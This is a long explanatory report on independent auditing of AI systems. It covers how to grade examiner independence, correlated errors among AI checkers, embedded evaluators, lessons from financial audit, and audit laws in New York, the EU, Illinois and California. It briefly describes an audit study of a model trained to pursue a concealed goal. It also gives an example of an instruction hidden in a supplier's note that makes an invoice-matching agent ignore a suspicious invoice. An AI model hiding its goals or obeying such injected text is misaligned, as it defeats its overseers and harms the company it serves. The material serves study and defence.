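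A regulator could test examiners by planting a fault in a system and seeing who finds it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. But if examiners know they are being tested, the result measures only their skill. To learn whether they would report a serious fault in a paying client's system, the regulator would have to disguise the test as an ordinary job.

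### Grading independence on three scales

Professional codes treat an auditor's independence as a matter of people and money, and an auditor either has it or does not. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, argue that this is too simple for AI agents, partly because examiners now use AI agents themselves. They grade each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales:

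- Principal independence concerns who controls the examiner, including who appoints and pays it.
- Substrate independence concerns shared technology. A system's substrate is the set of components whose failures it inherits, such as the underlying model, its training for safe behaviour, its tools, its filters and the computers it runs on.
- Evidence independence concerns who could have altered or invented the records without the examiner noticing.

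| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system or its operators review their own work | The examiner's AI uses the same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The system's own account of what it did |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different version of the model, with some shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs that the system cannot change but its provider can |
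| 2 | A separate organisation that the examined party hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools | Signed logs with an outside witness, so that later changes show |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the examiner, who has enforceable rights of access | No shared AI component, plus fixed checks that anyone can repeat | Records from sealed computing hardware, so that the provider cannot invent them |

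The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a regulator appoints the examiner, but the examiner runs the examined system's own model on that system's account of itself, the audit scores 3, 0 and 0, for an overall grade of 0. If either side won't disclose which components it uses, the substrate grade is at most 1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the scales with an AI agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders and deliveries. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in a note, and it makes the agent ignore a suspicious invoice. The company's internal audit team checks the work with a second agent built on the same model, using the provider's logs. The same instruction will probably fool the second agent. If an employee with access to the server then rewrites the log, nobody will be able to tell. The grade is 0, even though the audit team did real work. An outside firm using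 another vendor's model, a simple program that compares the invoices with the orders, and a protected log would do much better.

One estimate, based on assumed values rather than measurements, compares an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family with an internal team that has different technology and protected records. The outside firm catches and reports about 9 per cent of the faults the agent missed, counting only the type of fault the firm handles worst. The internal team manages 52 per cent. A company that relied on this estimate would spend money on different technology before hiring an outside firm.

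That ranking depends on the assumption that an internal team reports 60 per cent of the faults it finds. If it reported only about 10 per cent, the two arrangements would do equally well. Robodebt shows that such a low figure is possible, since lawyers and officials repeatedly found the fault and the scheme still continued for years. The value of using different technology therefore depends on whether the organisation listens to its own auditors.

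An audit with a high grade can still be incomplete. A log may be authentic but cover only part of what happened, so Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state what it covers and what it omits. They also want audit reports to publish all three grades, because two audits with the same overall grade can differ greatly in what they would find.

Published work on AI audits often fails to show that the examiner is independent. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that look beyond the model to how the parts of an AI system work together and with their surroundings. Most of these audits had no external, independent auditor, and nearly 75 per cent took an internal approach. More than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor was. In aviation, by contrast, certifying that an aircraft's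 systems work together normally requires independent outside auditors.

Davis and colleagues attribute the internal approach partly to developers having the data and model settings that an auditor needs. They searched the literature in November 2024, and about two-thirds of the documents they reviewed proposed an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The review therefore shows more about how researchers have designed such audits than about what companies do now.

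### Why many checks can amount to few

An organisation may try to make up for a weak check by adding more. How much this helps depends on whether the checks make the same mistakes. Let r be the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if every check misses exactly the same faults. Then n checks are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n unrelated results divides their variance, a measure of random error, by n. Correlation makes the variance of the average 1 + (n − 1) × r times larger, which has the same effect as having fewer results. With five checks and a correlation of 0.5, the value is

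5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 1.7.

A hundred such checks would still be worth slightly less than two, because the value can never exceed 1/r.

Two checks let more faults through when their errors are correlated. If each check misses 10 per cent of faults and their errors are unrelated, both miss 10 of every 1,000 faults. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both miss 55.

Correlations this high do occur in AI. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families judged other models' answers and were equivalent to only about two independent judges, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. The figure could be different for audits, since these models were judging answers rather than auditing systems, but it suggests that buying models from several vendors removes only part of the problem. Long before language models, software researchers found that 27 versions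 of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed together far more often than expected by chance.

Models from the same family probably share more errors than models from different vendors. They may have the same gaps in their training, follow the same hidden instructions and rate text like their own more highly. If a developer uses one version of its model to look for faults in another, many clean results are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Outside examiners have this problem too. METR, for example, used an OpenAI model and free credits in its investigation of OpenAI.

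The formula does not determine how many faults will escape a large panel of checks. Suppose nine checks each miss 10 per cent of faults, with a correlation of 0.44 between each pair. About 4.6 per cent of faults could escape all nine if some faults defeat every check, but the figure could be 0.9 per cent if faults range gradually from easy to hard. Adding checks helps more in the second case, but an organisation can't tell which case it is in by comparing its checks two at a time.

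For the most important points, an examiner can use a method that does not rely on AI. A short program can compare the amount on an invoice with the amount on the order, and a person can reread the contract. But people can also share errors, as the two Australian agencies did when both assumed that the automatic benefit cancellations were lawful.

### Ways to protect an examiner's independence

Random assignment prevents an organisation from shopping for a lenient examiner, and pooled fees stop it from using payment as a reward. They work best together, because a developer that must accept its assigned examiner but still negotiates the fee can pay too little for a thorough job. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has proposed an assignment and rating system for evaluators of frontier developers to prevent "evaluator shopping". The proposal would also require each of these developers to hire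 at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. The rating system's benefit would depend on who ran it, since developers who controlled the ratings could favour lenient evaluators.

Public examiners don't risk losing a client over their findings. The government pays the staff of the UK's AI Security Institute regardless of what they conclude about a model. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman was also a public body, and its first Robodebt report still helped the departments it was investigating. Public examiners may also face pressure when the government is the operator, or when ministers want to attract AI companies.

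Rotation limits how long an examiner and a client have to grow close, and a successor may notice what the last examiner overlooked. But the successor also lacks the last examiner's knowledge of the client, which is a serious loss when systems take months to understand. The European Union generally makes large listed companies change their audit firm after ten years, though countries can allow extensions. Because there are only a handful of AI evaluators, rotating individual staff may be more practical than rotating firms.

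Accreditation or state registration sets a minimum standard of competence and gives the examiner something to lose. ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 international standard for bodies that certify how organisations manage AI, requires those bodies to be impartial, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not address shared models or tamper-proof evidence. A licence is also weak protection if nobody checks the work. The auditors in Gujarat were licensed when they reported false measurements.

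A separate body can therefore check the auditors' work, as the engineers did in Gujarat. This is expensive, but checking a random sample of audits can influence all of them if the auditors cannot predict which will be checked.

### What financial audit shows

Financial auditing has tested these measures the longest. The American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts and overstating profits. In the previous year, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other services. Andersen could have lost both kinds of work if it had audited Enron strictly.

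Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars audit firms from selling many kinds of consulting to the listed companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to another partner after five years. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, hires, pays and supervises the auditor. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects audit firms, the largest of them every year, and can fine them or ban them from the work. Compulsory fees from listed companies and brokers pay for the board.

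The inspectors found that in 39 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2024, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion, down from 46 per cent in 2023. At the four largest firms, the rate fell from 26 to 20 per cent. The companies' accounts may still have been correct in these cases. The board deliberately selects many risky audits for review, so the figures overstate the rate for audits in general.

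Inspection nevertheless seems to help. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of whom worked in countries that did not allow the board to inspect them. Auditors who could face an inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The countries may have differed in other ways, but the result fits the findings from Gujarat.

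Audit firms can also cheat the inspectors. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits the board planned to inspect and improved the paperwork for some of them in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. The board's own position is also insecure. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish it and move its work to the securities regulator, though the measure did not survive in the Senate.

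Companies still pay their own auditors, so the reforms did not remove the central conflict. They made it less damaging by taking the choice of auditor away from managers and adding an inspector. This works partly because accounting has detailed standards. An inspector can open the auditor's files and check whether anyone confirmed a bank balance. An overseer of AI auditors could check whether they ran the tests they described, but without agreed standards it would struggle to judge whether those were the right tests.

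Financial auditors are also starting to use AI. According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, the UK's audit regulator reviewed the six largest British firms and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected audit quality. If the firms and their clients come to rely on the same few models, they may make the same errors, which the rules on fees and rotation will not address.

### Evaluators inside the company

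In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a different arrangement, in which examiners would work permanently inside the companies they check. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls on every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

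Amodei said he made the proposal because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Evaluators inside the company could look for what those pages leave out.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders usually tested a model shortly before its release, which is too late for some dangers. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers all internal uses of a model. Apollo is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this argument, but its point about timing is still valid.

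*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, under the proposal, the evaluators would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. But Anthropic kept the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, though it promised not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

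Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who have a desk and a badge and join the Friday drinks become part of the company and find it hard to criticise people who are almost friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Capture here means that an examiner comes to see matters as the examined organisation does, without being bribed or threatened. Chiodo also thought the first proposal already gave up too much by reserving a right to redact, and Edwards expected political and commercial considerations to decide what Anthropic removed.

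Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators station inside large banks, and the record of those supervisors gives their objection some weight. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. Beim's confidential report found that the New York Fed's examiners had often become too deferential to the banks, even though they were public officials with legal powers. Evaluators at an AI company have only the rights in their agreement with the company, which it could decline to renew.

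Keeping examiners at a distance also has drawbacks. Chiodo himself says that auditors need access to people above all, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. Examiners will struggle to get candid answers from staff over months without getting to know them. There are also few experts, and many have worked for the companies they would examine. Miles Brundage, who founded an institute to promote independent AI audits, previously advised OpenAI. In an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss how such a body can stay close enough to the industry to understand it while remaining independent.

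Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it decides which material falls into the categories it may redact. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. One evaluator it names is Accenture, a consultancy that announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to help businesses adopt its models. That resembles the mix of auditing and other business that Congress restricted after Enron.

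METR has so far disagreed with Anthropic in public. Before its staff were embedded at Anthropic, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These disagreements are evidence against complete capture. But the embedded team had been at work for only a few weeks, and capture can also keep examiners from asking some questions.

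METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe the important ones in general terms. Because readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, they have to rely more on its independence.

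Some of these weaknesses have practical remedies. METR could rotate its staff and have colleagues who never work at Anthropic review their evidence. A regulator or an arbitrator whom both sides accept could decide disputed redactions. If a public body appointed and paid the evaluators, the company could no longer end the arrangement. Amodei (2026) has since proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation cover embedded evaluators, and Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

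## Laws and pledges that call for outside audits, and what they have produced

Anthropic chose to let METR's staff in and could decline to renew the arrangement. A law can require outside examination, but it must specify which organisations need an examiner, who qualifies as one, what standard applies, who sees the result and what happens after a bad one. Most laws of this kind are so new that nobody has yet carried out an audit under them. The exception is New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software used for hiring and promotion. The city has enforced it since July 2023.

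### New York City's record

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), an employer that uses such software to fill jobs in the city must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates about the software. The auditor calculates the impact ratio for men and women and for racial and ethnic groups. If the software gives scores instead of picking people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

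Within the law's first year, 155 student investigators checked whether 391 employers were following it. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 per cent). Wright and colleagues, who reported the results in *Null Compliance* (2024), did not conclude that the other employers were breaking the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have used it but decided that the law did not cover them. An outsider cannot tell these employers from the ones that ignored the law, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

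The uncertainty comes from the law's definition, which covers software that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's narrow rules, software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's.

Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a formula that weights a software score at 40 per cent, an interview at 35 per cent and references at 25 per cent. The employer needs an audit because the score has the largest weight. If it changes the weights to 35 per cent for the score and 40 per cent for the interview, it no longer needs one, although the score will still change the outcome of many decisions. Only the employer knows the weights, and it does not have to file its reasoning with anyone.

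This discretion also makes the published audits hard to interpret. Nearly all the reports the students found had impact ratios above 0.8, the usual warning threshold. The software may have been fair, but employers with bad results also had good reason not to publish them. If 100 employers commission audits, 30 get a ratio below 0.8, and 25 of those 30 decide that the law does not apply to them, the public sees 75 reports. About 93 per cent of those reports have ratios of at least 0.8, compared with 70 per cent of all the audits.

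### Checking the enforcer

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that its enforcement was "ineffective", according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible breaches among the same companies.

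Both teams examined the same companies, so the difference in their findings must come from their methods. The comparison resembles the one in Gujarat, where engineers repeated the pollution auditors' measurements, but it is less conclusive because the Comptroller counted possible breaches and nobody has established how many were real.

The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day counts separately, so an employer that used an unaudited tool for a full year could owe roughly $180,000 to $550,000. But employers were unlikely to have to pay, because the department relied mainly on complaints, and a rejected applicant rarely knows that software was involved, let alone that an audit is missing. Researchers from Cornell University, the institute Data & Society and Consumer Reports studied how job seekers used the law and concluded that people could not be expected to find or use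 the notices and audits, as Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains.

Since the Comptroller's review, the department has committed to more proactive enforcement. This could help with employers that ignore the law, because inspectors, unlike students searching the web, can ask how an employer weights a score. It would not help with employers that have set the weights so that the law does not apply.

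### An audit without a pass mark

Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so even full enforcement would not make an employer stop using biased software. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied and may keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply. A rejected applicant could cite the published figure in a lawsuit, which gives employers another reason to decide they do not need an audit.

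According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the city's rules also do not specify how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it. Auditors may leave out data from particular periods if the report discloses this. A vendor can also commission one audit that pools data from several employers, which may hide a poor result at one of them.

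Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, analysed audits under the law while building software to automate them. They identified problems with the reliability of the data, the choice of metrics and the range of groups covered. For example, the law does not require figures on age or disability. Both work for Eticas, a company that sells such software, so they gain if cities require more thorough audits, but their criticism agrees with that of researchers without this commercial interest.

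The law has produced some publicly available statistics and an unusually good study of how a disclosure rule can fail. There is little evidence that the law has made hiring fairer, since nobody has compared the software before and after the audits.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act relies on conformity assessment, a procedure for showing that a system the Act classes as high-risk meets its requirements before going on sale. These requirements include risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. The law firm Cooley sees a similar push for "documented and verifiable compliance" in these requirements and in newer American audit laws.

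The EU AI Act lets most developers of high-risk systems assess their own systems, although many people believe an outside assessor must approve every one. The Act lists eight areas of high-risk use: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as benefits and credit, law enforcement, migration, and the courts and elections. In every area except biometrics, Article 43 prescribes "internal control", which involves no outside body.

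A company that sells hiring software, for instance, checks that its own quality management and technical documents meet the Act's requirements. It also checks that its design process and monitoring plan match those documents. If it is satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the software and enters it in an EU database. If it later changes the software substantially, it has to repeat the assessment.

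The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their developers may use internal control only if they fully apply the official technical standards for meeting the Act's requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body, a certification organisation approved by a national government. The developer normally chooses and pays this body, but a public authority takes its place if police, immigration or asylum authorities are going to use the system. AI inside products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, goes through the approval process for those products.

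The Act also lets developers decide that a system in one of the listed areas is not high-risk, for example because it only does a narrow preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. This exemption is never available for systems that build profiles of individuals. Developers who use it must write down their reasons and show them to the authorities on request. This is better than New York's approach, where an employer can reach a similar conclusion without leaving any record.

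The Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people, even if those programs cause harm. Robodebt's income averaging was simple division, so it probably would not have needed any assessment.

The high-risk rules have not yet taken effect. Amendments in 2026 moved their start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those that public authorities use must eventually comply.

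Self-assessment has the weaknesses of other internal checks, but it does more than a voluntary promise. The developer has to make specific claims in writing, and the authorities can later test those claims, investigate and impose fines. Such a document would have been useful in the Robodebt case, where officials never had to state in public why averaging was lawful.

Other laws require more independence. The EU's Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before anyone uses them and again after significant changes.

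### Illinois: a compulsory audit of the largest developers

On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect in January 2027, and the audit rules take effect a year later. They apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, including those of affiliated companies.

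The act concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition also requires that the model do one of a few things, such as give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision or escape its developer's control. A model that wrongly refused benefits to thousands of people would not normally meet this definition.

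Each large developer must publish a framework that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, the security of its weights, the use of outside evaluators, and risks from models used only inside the company. The developer must also hire a third party each year to check whether it has complied with this part of the act. The duty to report serious incidents is in a different part, so the audit does not have to cover it.

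Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor must also have staff or contractors with expertise in the safety of frontier models. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. This arrangement would score 2 out of 3 on the scale that Ghanem and Al-Bander propose for control over the examiner.

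The rules on access are stronger. They entitle the auditor to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor can therefore check the published account of a model's risks against the unredacted one, which the public cannot do. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

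The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material departures from the act, and assess internal controls in detail. It must also assess whether senior staff have the power to make the framework work. This requirement is useful because Stelling and colleagues found little on the subject in most of the company frameworks they scored.

The act's main weakness is that it has auditors judge each developer against the developer's own framework. The state specifies which subjects the framework must cover, but developers decide how much risk is acceptable and what to do about it. Suppose one company promises to stop training a model if it passes a test of bioweapons knowledge, and another promises only to "consider appropriate measures". If both models pass and both companies continue training, the auditor should report a breach by the first company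 but may find nothing wrong at the second. A company can therefore reduce its chance of a bad audit by promising less, although it would have to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and justify it.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency. It may first remove material if it considers this necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the type of material removed and explain why. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that the state has no explicit right to see the full text. However, the act exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters evidently thought officials might obtain one. The developer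 must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards.

A bad report has no automatic consequence, and the act does not say that the developer must follow the auditor's recommendations. The attorney general can, however, sue a company that fails to follow its own framework, misleads the public about it or skips the audit. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is 0.2 and 0.6 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company that the audit rules cover. Private citizens cannot sue under the act. Cooley warns its clients that the reports could become "roadmaps for regulators", and supporters of the law hope for roughly the same thing.

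### California: rules for auditors, but no required audit

California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. Neither law requires any company to have an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. Senate Bill 813 expressly provides that nobody has to undergo an audit to develop or operate an AI system in the state (enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026).

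SB 813 creates an official status for examiners. By January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. Applicants must show they are competent and describe the tests and methods they intend to use. The agency must consider whether they have enough technical expertise, manage conflicts of interest and are free from the control of the companies they assess. The organisations may accept payment from those companies at market rates, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also create a procedure for suspending organisations that misrepresent their work, lose their independence or handle security badly.

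Earlier versions of the bill went much further. One would have protected a developer from liability for injuries if an approved body had certified its model. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to disprove. Another version would have set up a state commission to write audit standards, but an amendment removed that provision in late August. Under the final law, a court hearing a claim for harm may consider an audit, but the audit does not decide the case.

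This last change matters because protecting certified companies from lawsuits would have given companies a strong motive to look for the most lenient certifier, and injured people would have borne the losses from the certifier's mistakes. Under the enacted law, a good audit still helps a company in court, but the other side can challenge the auditor's methods.

The companion law, Assembly Bill 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may offer or carry out a "covered" audit in California without registering. A covered audit is one that checks the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs in order to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains detailed rules of conduct:

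- Auditors may not assess their own work or a company in which they have a significant interest.
- Someone who worked on the subject of the audit for the company in the previous 12 months may not take part.
- Nobody may seek or accept a job with the company while auditing it.
- The report must state what the auditor did not assess and what evidence or access was missing.
- Auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct.

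The public will be able to report a registered auditor to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Licensed accountants automatically satisfy many of the rules if they follow their profession's standards.

An earlier version of the rule on jobs barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, but under the final text they can start the day after they finish. An auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient, even without discussing it with anyone.

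AB 1405 also requires auditors to give their report only to the company. Unless another law requires publication, the company can keep a bad result private. In this respect, a Californian audit could be less useful to the public than one under New York's law, although it might examine the system far more thoroughly.

California's legislature had repeatedly considered compulsory audits, but by July 2026 it had not enacted a bill that required an independent audit of an AI system. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists several proposals. One was an annual audit requirement in an early version of the state's 2025 law on frontier developers. Lawmakers removed that requirement before passing the law, and they did the same with a bill on companion chatbots.

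### The federal draft and the White House accord

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, a text for comment with no legal force. The Assembly committee's summary describes a stricter scheme than the one in Illinois. Large frontier developers would have to hire a verification organisation twice a year. A federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license these organisations and could suspend them.

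Under the draft, the examiners would check compliance and judge whether a developer's safety framework is adequate. In Illinois, an examiner who thinks a framework is too weak can say so only as a recommendation. Developers would have to provide unredacted records and access to staff. The federal centre would receive the results and could refer a case to the US attorney general.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a pledge, not a law. It describes four layers of control but sets no penalty, names no enforcer and does not define independence. A signatory could hire an examiner with close business ties to it and still claim to have kept its word. American consumer law can treat a company's broken public promise as deception, but a regulator would first have to show that the promise was specific enough to break. The accord creates little accountability by Bovens's definition, because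 signatories do not have to explain themselves to any particular forum and face no set consequence.

| Regime | Who is examined, and by whom | Standard | Who sees the result | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, since 2023 | Employers that give hiring software enough weight, by an auditor whom they or the vendor hire | No pass mark; the auditor reports impact ratios | The public, in summary | Nothing under this law. Fines are for missing audits and notices. |
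| EU AI Act, most listed uses, from December 2027 | Developers, by themselves | The Act's requirements | Authorities, on request | The developer must correct the system before selling it. |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The largest frontier developers, by a third party they hire | The act and the developer's own framework | The state and the public, with redactions | Recommendations, and penalties if the attorney general proves a breach. |
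| California, from 2028 and 2029 | Nobody has to be. Companies may hire designated or registered auditors. | Mostly the auditor's choice | The company | Nothing automatic. Auditors can lose their status for misconduct. |
| Federal draft | Large frontier developers, by a licensed organisation they hire | The draft's requirements and the adequacy of the framework | A federal centre | Possible referral to the US attorney general. |

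### Objections and replies

Companies that work across the United States complain that each state is writing its own rules. TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed SB 813 partly because Ohio and Connecticut were considering similar schemes based on different assumptions. It feared that developers would face several technically incompatible sets of "best practices". The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, wants governments to use international standards instead.

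So far, the state laws on frontier developers do not differ much. DLA Piper calls those in California, New York and Illinois "very similar" in scope and substance apart from the audit, and sees an emerging national standard. Illinois also has a procedure for developers to comply by following an equivalent federal law, if one exists and requires comparable audits. SB 813 requires its agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept audits a company has already had for similar purposes. The objection would be stronger if several states required audits with conflicting criteria, but at present only Illinois requires one from frontier developers.

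Several of these organisations have interests on more than one side. OpenAI publicly supported the Illinois law, although it belongs to the alliance that opposed California's much milder one. The accounting firm EY, which sells audits, also belongs to the alliance. Eticas, which makes audit software, was a registered supporter of SB 813. Anthropic supported the Illinois law too, and its chief executive called in June 2026 for compulsory testing of frontier models by qualified third parties. A company that already admits outside evaluators has less to lose from such a rule than competitors that do not.

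Cost matters far more to small companies than to those the Illinois audit covers. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's services, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That is less than 0.1 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but 20 per cent for a start-up that takes in $2 million. OpenAI provided the services free, which a small developer under investigation could hardly afford to do.

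An impact-ratio audit costs much less than an investigation of that kind, and employers in New York can share one through their vendor. The revenue threshold in Illinois exempts start-ups altogether, even though a small company could train a dangerous model with rented computers. Training above 10²⁶ operations is very expensive, however. The Business Software Alliance also doubts that California's audits will remain voluntary. It argues that companies will feel pressure to buy an audit for protection if courts may treat one as evidence of care. It wanted the law to say that the lack of an audit cannot by itself establish negligence. The final text does not include this, though it does say that failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself create liability.

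Opponents and supporters largely agree that standards for AI audits are immature. In a joint letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations called the field "virtually non-existent" and said it had no established procedures and too few people to do the work. The Business Software Alliance concludes that the state should decide which uses of AI need an outside check before it regulates the people who carry it out. It recommends that, until then, companies assess the impact of their own high-risk systems.

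The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supported both Californian bills, replies that the lack of agreed tests and qualified testers becomes harder to defend as AI systems grow more capable. The Assembly committee took the trade associations' letter as an argument for the legislation, because the associations asked for certified auditors who are accountable for misconduct and AB 1405 provides something close to that. Waiting also has a practical drawback, because few people will train as AI auditors, and few bodies will write detailed standards, if no one has to buy an audit. Illinois may solve this problem by creating demand. But its first auditors will have to apply "generally accepted auditing standards" to questions that those standards barely address, so their reports may differ for reasons unrelated to the companies.

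The recommendation to rely on companies' own assessments is less convincing, because such assessments give no protection where managers do not want to hear about a fault, as in Robodebt. They are cheap and can uncover honest mistakes, and the EU will depend on them for most high-risk systems.

A weak audit can also reassure people who would otherwise have stayed cautious. The Business Software Alliance points out that a state designation gives an examiner credibility with customers and courts, while SB 813 sets no minimum experience for examiners and does not require independent validation of their methods. The alliance's members would be examined, so they have an interest in fewer audits, but the risk is real. Robodebt's defenders used the Ombudsman's first report to reassure people, and a New York employer can advertise a good impact ratio even though the ratio doesn't measure whether its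 software picks capable people.

Under AB 1405, California must publish a statement that registering an auditor is not an endorsement, but few customers will read it. SB 813 requires no such statement about the organisations the state designates. AB 1405 also requires auditors to list what they could not check, which is more useful, but they have to show that list only to the company. In Illinois, the published report has to describe the auditor's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, subject to redactions. Readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor tested a claim or only read the company's documents about it.

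## Reporting and investigating incidents

An incident investigation starts after something has gone wrong, whereas an audit examines a system at a time and on terms arranged in advance. An incident is an event in which a system causes harm, or acts outside its intended operation in a way that could have caused harm. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus while children are boarding, that is an incident even if the car hits nobody.

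First, somebody has to notice an incident and recognise that the system failed. The operator then reports it to an outside body and preserves the evidence, which for software includes the logs, any video and the exact version that was running. An investigator reconstructs what happened and looks for the cause, which may lie in the code, the training, the staff or their instructions. Publishing the findings lets other operators check for the same fault.

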